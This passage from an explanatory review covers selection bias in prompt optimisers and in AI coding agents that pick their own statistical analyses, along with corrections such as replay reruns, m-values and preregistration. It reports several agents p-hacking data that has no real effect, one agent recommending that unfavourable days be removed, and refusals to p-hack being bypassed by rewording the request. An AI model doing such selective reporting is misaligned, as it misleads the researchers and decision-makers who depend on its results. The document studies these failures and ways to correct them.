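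For later generations the estimate is too high. With 16 items, the gains from changes accepted against an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 for fresh items. A plausible reason is that the current instruction was selected partly because it scored well on these items by chance, so a rewrite has to beat an inflated score without the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and note that they have not isolated it from other causes.

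Lock-in may explain why fresh items don't necessarily improve the search. In a small exploratory experiment on TREC with 64 items and three seeds, drawing a new selection set in every generation raised accepted changes from 16 to 33, but the final gain was 14.4 points, against 21.3 with reuse. Liu and colleagues found that reusing items improved their optimiser's results by 1.4 points. Reuse makes the optimiser's score an unreliable measure of progress, but it doesn't necessarily make the optimiser's choices worse.

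### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang then tested two established optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2, using a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter one to write the prompts. GEPA rewrites prompts after reviewing failures and returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed pool of instructions and searches it using validation scores.

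With 16 validation items and 2,250 scoring calls, GEPA's validation score showed a gain of 45.0 points on TREC, but the true gain was 18.5, an overstatement of 26.5 points. With 256 items, the validation score showed a gain of 17.0 points and the true gain was 19.0. MIPROv2's largest overstatement with 16 items was 6.6 points, on Banking77, where the validation score rose by 5 points but the returned programs were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt. MIPROv2's overstatement was probably smaller because it chose among at most 16 new instructions, while GEPA had collected 91 candidates on average.

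GEPA's true gain did not depend on the size of the validation set, because a smaller set needed fewer evaluations per candidate and so allowed more search. With 256 items, the same budget produced only nine candidates. MIPROv2 evaluated the same instructions with both set sizes, and on TREC the larger set raised its true gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. These findings do not cast doubt on the results in the original GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

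Selection scores are most misleading when there is little left to gain. Hu and Tang restarted the self-improvement loop from a competent instruction. With 16 items, the selection scores rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but true accuracy changed by only −1.5 and 0.2 points. GEPA, started from a strong prompt, appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks but truly gained 1.6 and 4.1. The loop figures include four seeds that Hu and Tang added after seeing results from the first four, so they label the combined p-values exploratory.

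### Testing each change before accepting it

One remedy is to accept a change only if the new prompt is significantly better than the old one. McNemar's test suits this purpose because it uses only the items that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. If the new prompt is no better, its chance of winning each such item is at most 1/2. A new prompt that wins all five of five such items therefore has a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031.

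McNemar's test requires a fixed number of items. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saves model calls. It works like a bet:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. On each item where the prompts disagree, bet half the wealth on the new prompt. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.
3. Accept the new prompt if the wealth ever reaches 20.
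4. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the new prompt is no better, the bet is fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 and stops at 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks it. Accepting the new prompt only when the wealth reaches 20 limits the chance of a false acceptance to the same 5%. Reaching 20 takes at least eight more wins than losses.

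Shawn tried this on Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with 40 items for choosing changes and 120 for checking them. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes did not raise accuracy on the 120 items, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes. When Shawn planted one harmful sentence that the optimiser could remove, PACE accepted only its removal.

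The 5% guarantee applies to a single candidate chosen without using the test items. If a loop writes four versions, none a real improvement, and tests the one that scores best on those items, the chance of a false acceptance can reach 19%, because the test passes whenever any of the four would have passed. Testing the winner at 0.0125 would fix this part of the problem.

Reuse is harder to repair, because an equally good rewrite no longer has an even chance of winning each disagreement. Suppose the current instruction solved 14 of the 16 items but would average 12 in the long run. An equally good rewrite with independent errors will usually solve about 12 and lose most of the disagreements, so the test becomes too strict. If the model wrote the rewrite after seeing failures on those same items, as in BudgetAPO, the rewrite may fix exactly those items and win most of the disagreements without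 being better in general, which makes the test too lenient. The true error rate depends on the balance of these effects and can be above or below the nominal 5%.

Even with a valid test at every step, 20 useless candidates would produce one false acceptance per run on average. Shawn states that the guarantee applies to each decision, not to the whole run, and treats the effect of reusing test items as an empirical question.

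### Acceptance rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang's planned study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first was McNemar's test at 0.05. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best candidate on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help and accepted a change only if its expected true gain was positive.

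With 16 items, no rule beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. McNemar's test accepted three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 under greedy acceptance. Accepting so few changes did no harm on Banking77, where there was no improvement to find, but on TREC it gave up 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. On average, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance and the pilot-based rule 2.1 points below, but neither difference was significant. For the pilot-based rule, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 3.2 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

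The stricter rules did help in isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, while the pilot-based rule raised it by 0.28 and PACE raised it by 0.02. Hu and Tang tested the published form of PACE only on isolated decisions with fresh items, so they have not shown how it performs over a whole run. They also did not reproduce the decline that Shawn saw under greedy acceptance. Their greedy runs on Banking77 ended 0.6 points below the start, which is within the noise.

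### Sixty-four untouched items

The more reliable remedy is to leave the search unchanged and measure its result on items not used in selection. Hu and Tang scored only the starting and final instructions on such items. The table shows the error in the estimated gain for runs with 16 selection items, under every acceptance rule.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra model calls | Average error (points) | Typical error of one estimate (points) |
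|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score, shrunk using the run's own data | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Testing on 64 untouched items adds a tenth to the cost of the run and removes the average bias. But the average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points, so a single estimate with an error of about 6 points can hardly show whether a particular run improved anything. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. The shrinkage method adds no cost and has a small average error, but it overestimates the gain on some tasks and underestimates it on others.

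The held-out items must not be used to choose between runs either. If a developer checks ten runs on the same 64 held-out items and publishes the best one, the reported score has again been selected from several.

### SIREN

Sometimes a researcher has a reasonably large set of fresh items but still needs some of them to choose among several finalists. Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN, a reporting method, for this situation. In their experiments on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, it worked as follows:

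1. The optimiser searches with 100 questions, and the researcher freezes a shortlist of six or ten prompts.
2. The researcher takes a separate pool of 1,251 mathematics or 1,101 law questions and splits it at random into two halves.
3. The prompts' scores on the first half determine a weight for each prompt, with higher scores earning more weight.
4. The estimate for this split is the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
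5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and averages the results.

Within each split, SIREN chooses the weights on some questions and scores them on others, so luck in the choice does not inflate the score. To provide a confidence interval, it calculates how much each question affects the estimate, both through the weights and through the held-out scores. It then multiplies each question's total contribution by a random number, adds up the results, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the estimate would vary with a different pool of questions, which doesn't require running the optimiser again.

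SIREN uses weights instead of picking a single winner in each split because, when two prompts are nearly tied, the winner changes from split to split and the calculation doesn't account for that variation. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and between 93.7% and 96.0% with weights. With 50 equally good configurations and 500 items, the usual interval around the best observed score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed it was too high.

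Zhang and colleagues used SIREN to test whether tuned prompts were better than the default one across 176 combinations of model, subject, optimiser and search budget. SIREN was right in 167 cases, and the best observed score was right in 109. That comparison favours SIREN, because the right answer was defined by the long-run value of SIREN's own weighted average. When the researchers judged each method against its own target, both were right in 165 cases, with average errors of 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the best observed score. This second comparison favours the best observed score, because the researchers took the scores on the whole pool as the true ones and so couldn't detect luck in the highest of them.

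The weighted average is also odd to report, because it describes picking a prompt from the shortlist at random with nearly equal chances, whereas most developers will deploy the best one.

SIREN's guarantee takes the shortlist from the completed search as given, so its interval does not include the variation from rerunning the optimiser and getting different finalists. Zhang and colleagues examined this variation by rerunning the search ten times with one model on the law questions. The prompts that the optimiser returned averaged 35.2% on fresh questions, and SIREN's weighted rule from a single run scored 34.7%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, which is too wide to establish that the two agree within the researchers' preset margin of one point.

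The guarantee also requires a pool that the optimiser never used, so it does not apply to someone who has only the log of a loop that ran on 16 items. If the optimiser has already selected one prompt, a researcher with 1,101 unused questions can score that prompt on them once. The standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the ordinary p-value would be valid.

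## AI agents that choose their own analysis

A coding agent is a language model that can read files and write and run programs. Given a dataset and a question, it looks at the data, runs some analyses and returns one finding with one p-value. Unlike a prompt optimiser, it often leaves no clear list of what it tried. Even if it logs every analysis, those analyses are the wrong set to correct for, because the agent would have run different ones on different data.

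### One test that could have been another

In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described this problem in human researchers and called it the garden of forking paths. An analyst who runs a single test in good faith may still have a false-positive rate above 5% if they chose the test after looking at the data and would have chosen another had the data looked different.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give the example of an analyst who studies the effect of minimum wages on employment and can look at teenagers or adults. Suppose the minimum wage affects neither group. The analyst sees that employment changed more among teenagers and tests only them. If the two groups' results are independent and equally precise, this amounts to reporting the smaller of two p-values, so the chance of a false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²,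 or 9.75%. A Bonferroni correction for the number of tests run would not help, because the analyst ran only one.

Berrar's definition of a p-value covers agents that choose their own analysis, since it includes tests that the investigator would have run but didn't. Adjusting the p-value for those tests is easy when the analysis has two forks. But nobody can list all the tests open to an agent that chooses its own outcome, sample and regression, and the same is true of a prompt optimiser.

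### Compelling findings in data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a programme that helps people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants, and a random half joined the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, after six and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers told an AI agent which type of regression to use but let it choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the variables to adjust for. They asked it for one compelling, defensible finding to motivate the team's next study.

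OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets (its code failed on one other dataset). On the same task, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%.

Picking the best of the 18 outcome measures would not be enough to produce Luna's 98%. The smallest of 18 independent p-values is at or below 0.05 in only 60% of datasets, and correlation between the outcomes lowers that figure. Luna must also have varied the subgroups or the regressions.

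The researchers took programs that the agent had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effect. The programs found an effect 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, so the individual tests were sound and the false positives came from the choice of analysis.

Agents might behave unusually on simulated data, so the researchers repeated the exercise with data from three published economics experiments. They shuffled who had received the treatment in two of them and added an imaginary treatment to the third, so there was again no real effect to find. Luna reported a significant effect on 99 of 102 datasets.

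### How much depends on the request

These agents were asked for something compelling, but in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) told agents which answer to find. They gave two agents the same US health survey data and restricted both to defensible methods. The agent asked to show that people with more vitamin D are less depressed reported p = 0.0006, and the agent asked to show no link reported p = 0.855.

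The two results conflict less than they appear to from their p-values. The first agent estimated that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second agent's interval, in the same units, runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found "no link" partly because it chose an analysis that gave an interval 2.4 times as wide.

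People at work also push agents toward p-hacking, which means changing the analysis until the result is significant. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff interpret A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days.

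Some users asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. A four-week experiment contains four separate weeks, so if the change had no effect, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of them is significant. The 18 other seven-day periods, which overlap with these, raise that chance further.

Meta designed the agent so that ordinary code, not the language model, calculates every number it reports. That prevents invented figures but not p-hacking, where every number is correct and the error is in choosing which to report. The company now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, and for cases where someone excluded data or extended an experiment after seeing the results.

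Agents refuse some requests to p-hack. But *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a 2026 study by Samuel Asher and others that Daley and colleagues cite, found that rewording the request can get around the refusal. One Meta user asked whether there were any valid reasons to remove a particular date.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. Most of the colleagues they surveyed beforehand expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the logs and code showed no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a claim more attractive. The agents instead dropped their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results.

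Those negative results involved selection too. The agents gave up their hypotheses after small experiments, mostly on synthetic or hand-picked data, that could easily have missed real effects, and then presented the failures as findings. One of the original papers' authors reviewed the agent's version and wrote that its results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". Corrections for multiple tests can't help here because they guard only against false positives. The study covers two research questions and a handful of runs, so it shows that agents don't always seek significant results, but not how often they do.

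### Why the agents' own corrections failed

In the trials without effects, the agents disclosed a search and corrected for it in many of their reports. Sol, Sonnet and Opus did so for nearly all of their significant findings and counted a median of 312 to 378 tests. Luna did so for 58% of its significant findings.

With 300 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00017, which would have ruled out most of the false findings. But the agents never submitted the corrected p-value with their finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected value in their opening.

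The corrections also weren't guaranteed to control the familywise error rate, because Bonferroni and Holm require the researcher to fix the family of tests before seeing the data, and the agents counted the tests they happened to run.

Gunsilius and colleagues show how unstable such a count is, using data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 comparison of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Sol found that employment had risen in New Jersey, with p = 0.027. It counted 26 regressions, and Holm's procedure raised the p-value to 0.70. When Sol analysed random subsamples of the same restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The adjusted p-value would have been 0.16 with a count of 6 and 1 with a count of 194.

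The list of 26 was also incomplete, since between 25% and 36% of Sol's reruns ended with an analysis that was not on it. That made it too short for a valid correction, although correcting for those 26 analyses alone was enough to make the result non-significant. A family that included every analysis the reruns reported would have 129 members, and correcting for 38 is enough to raise the p-value of 0.027 to 1.

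Whether a real effect was reported as significant could depend on whether the agent corrected for multiple tests. Sol reported the same analysis on all 49 simulated trials with a moderate true effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. A p-value of 0.01 was significant only in the uncorrected runs.

### Rerunning the agent

A coding agent can do something that a human analyst can't, which is to start the analysis again with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result:

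1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value p.
2. The researcher draws random subsamples of the data, often a tenth of its size, and runs the agent's finished code on each. This is cheap, because the agent itself is not involved.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the code gives a p-value of p or less, and an unfavourable group, where it gives a higher one.
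4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses subsamples from both groups and chooses its own analysis each time.
5. The researcher counts how often it picks the original analysis again. The share is a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the unfavourable one.

The corrected p-value is

p′ = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀).

The formula follows from the flat distribution of p-values when the null hypothesis is true. A share p of all possible datasets would then give this analysis a p-value of p or less, and the agent would report the analysis on a fraction a₁ of them. It would also report the analysis on a fraction a₀ of the remaining share, 1 − p. So p′ is the share of datasets with a p-value of p or less among all those on which the agent would report this analysis.

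If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value doesn't change. If it picks the analysis only when the result is favourable, a₀ is zero and p′ is 1. For the analyst who chooses between teenagers and adults and gets p = 0.05 for teenagers, a₁ is 0.975 and a₀ is 0.475. The formula gives 0.0975, which matches the direct calculation.

Inference conditional on selection limits false positives to 5% among the times the agent reports a given analysis. A Bonferroni correction over a fixed family limits the error only on average over everything the agent might report. If the agent reports an analysis rarely, and almost only when it is significant, that analysis could still be a false positive in far more than 5% of the times it is reported.

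### An example with survey data

Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna immigration figures and survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. They wrote the prompt as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted the most compelling finding on immigration and support for the welfare state. Luna ran the same regression on six questions about government responsibilities and reported the result for the one about the unemployed, because its negative estimate was the clearest. Where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

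The researchers reran Luna on 1,000 subsamples, each containing 16 of the 46 countries. Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of the 500 favourable subsamples and on 32 of the 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064.

If immigration had no effect on this answer, about 123 of 10,000 datasets would give a p-value of 0.0123 or less. Luna would report this analysis for 15.8% of those 123, or 19 datasets, and for 6.4% of the other 9,877, or 632. So 19 of its 651 reports would have a p-value of 0.0123 or less, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.030.

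The finding remains significant even after allowing for the limited number of reruns. A Bonferroni correction for the six questions would have given a p-value of 0.074. The replay correction is milder because Luna often chose this question even when its result was unfavourable.

With the fast-food data, Luna's original p-value was 0.025. Luna picked the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value to 0.043. The upper end of the confidence band was 0.052, so the researchers could no longer call the result significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5's choice of analysis showed no dependence on the result with these data. On the full dataset, it declined to lead with the most significant result, on the grounds that choosing the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. But it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated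 trials without effects, so good practice on one task does not guarantee it on another.

### Checking against a known selector

Nobody knows the true selection rule of a language model, so the researchers also tested the method on a simple program whose rule they had written. The program calculates six independent p-values from data with no effects. It reports the smallest with probability 0.8 and a random one otherwise. The probability that its reported p-value is at or below u is

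0.2u + 0.8 × (1 − (1 − u)⁶).

For u = 0.05 this is 0.222, so a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 22% of the time. After an exact correction, a reported p-value is significant only if it is about 0.010 or lower.

The replay method came close to the exact correction without using the formula. With 100 reruns in each group, it declared 4.2% of 400 datasets significant and agreed with the exact correction on 98.0% of the 400. With 1,000 reruns in each group, it declared 6.0% significant and agreed on 99.8%.

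### False positives and power with real agents

For agents, the researchers count a result as significant only if the upper end of the confidence band for p′ is below 0.05. The table compares this rule with the p-values Luna reported and with a test a researcher fixed in advance.

| Data | Datasets | Agent's own p-value significant | Significant after replay correction | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
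| Simulated trials, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Real studies, placebo treatment | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed almost all false positives. The corrected rates were five of 99 datasets and six of 102, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

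Luna's choices depended heavily on the results. In the simulated trials without effects, it picked its original analysis again on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of unfavourable ones. The median correction multiplied the p-value by 19, so a typical finding needed an original p-value of about 0.0026 to remain significant.

The error rate is low partly because the researchers set the p-value to 1 by convention when none of the reruns picked the original analysis, which left the formula with no data. This happened on 19 of the 99 datasets, and all five false positives came from the other 80.

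The replay method has less power than a test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the fixed test detected the effect 78.8% of the time and the replay method 49.5%. Some of that loss comes from Luna's choices rather than the correction. On 12 of the 99 datasets, Luna reported an outcome that the programme had not changed, and its analyses would have been significant on only 67.9% of new datasets of the same size.

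The 5.1% in the first row comes from 640 reruns per dataset, while the other rows use 240. With 240 reruns, the first row would be 2.0%, so the method was stricter than necessary when the researchers measured its power. More reruns would probably recover some of the lost power.

### When the replay correction is valid

The correction assumes that selection is stable, meaning that the agent's choice depends on the result in the same way in a subsample as in the full dataset. Suppose a programme improves health but not earnings, and the health effect is three standard errors on the full data. An agent that reports the most significant result will report earnings only if chance makes the earnings result more extreme than the health result. In a subsample a tenth the size, the health effect averages less than one standard error, so the agent will often report earnings with a much weaker result.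 The reruns would therefore underestimate the correction that the earnings finding needs. Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that more reruns would not fix it.

Selection must also be recurring, meaning that the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again when rerun. With an instruction such as "find me something interesting", each rerun can choose a different analysis, and then the correction can't be applied. A narrower question makes the method more likely to work.

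The researcher has to write the prompt before seeing the data. The reruns reproduce the agent's choices, but not those of a person who reads the first answer and asks for another. The guarantee would not cover the Meta employees who kept asking for a significant week.

The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately, because the researcher uses that description to decide whether two runs match. The dataset must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so the method cannot be used on a single time series.

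Rerunning an agent can be slow, since in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its code took to run. It also requires the same model, prompt and files, which outsiders often lack. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Code was available for 20 of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only nine.

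### Comparing an analysis with other analyses

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) run many AI agents with different instructions on one dataset and collect every analysis the agents considered. A reported result's m-value is twice the share of these analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. If the reported result were picked at random from the collection, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A low m-value therefore suggests that the analysis was chosen to produce the result.

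Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value for Luna's finding on immigration. They gave 60 agents pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral instructions, and the agents produced 811 analyses. About 12% of these had results at least as negative as the reported one, which gave an m-value of 0.23. By this measure the finding was ordinary, even though the reruns had shown that Luna was 2.4 times as likely to report it when the result was favourable.

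Both measurements can be right, because agents that all search for significance in the same way make one another's findings look typical. An unremarkable m-value therefore does not protect against a false positive.

The m-value also depends on which agents contribute to the collection. Adding agents with extreme instructions would make extreme results look more normal. Conversely, newer models may ignore the instructions meant to produce variety. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent found a significant effect in the direction of its assigned view.

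The replay correction doesn't measure how much the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis, so the m-value and the collection of analyses are still useful. A corrected p-value of 0.030 applies to one regression, and another defensible regression on the same data might support the opposite conclusion.

### Preregistration

A researcher can avoid the forks by preregistering, which means publicly committing to a hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. If the researcher keeps to the plan, the ordinary p-value is valid. This is the "fixed in advance" test in the table above, which had the most power.

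That advantage depends on knowing what to test. The researcher in the simulation had registered employment after 12 months, one of the four measures out of 18 that the programme changed. A registered test of debt or health would have found no effect. An agent that explores first can discover which outcome the programme changes, and the researcher can then register that analysis and run it on data the agent has not seen.

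*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) extends preregistration to studies that use language models as subjects in psychological experiments or economic games. Another run takes seconds and costs cents, whereas the cost of recruiting more human participants discourages a long search through configurations.

To show the size of the problem, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

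In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the rules for handling refusals, and the main outcome and its test. They also state how many prompts and models they tried in pilot runs.

The pilot history matters because registration protects only the registered configuration. If someone tries 15 prompts and registers the one that showed anchoring most clearly, a significant result on new questions doesn't support a claim about language models in general, because the other 14 prompts may have shown no anchoring.

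In psychology, preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if registration reduces selection. Human experiments take weeks, so they are harder to run secretly before registration. An experiment on a language model can take minutes, so a researcher could register it after seeing the result, and a reader would have no way to tell.
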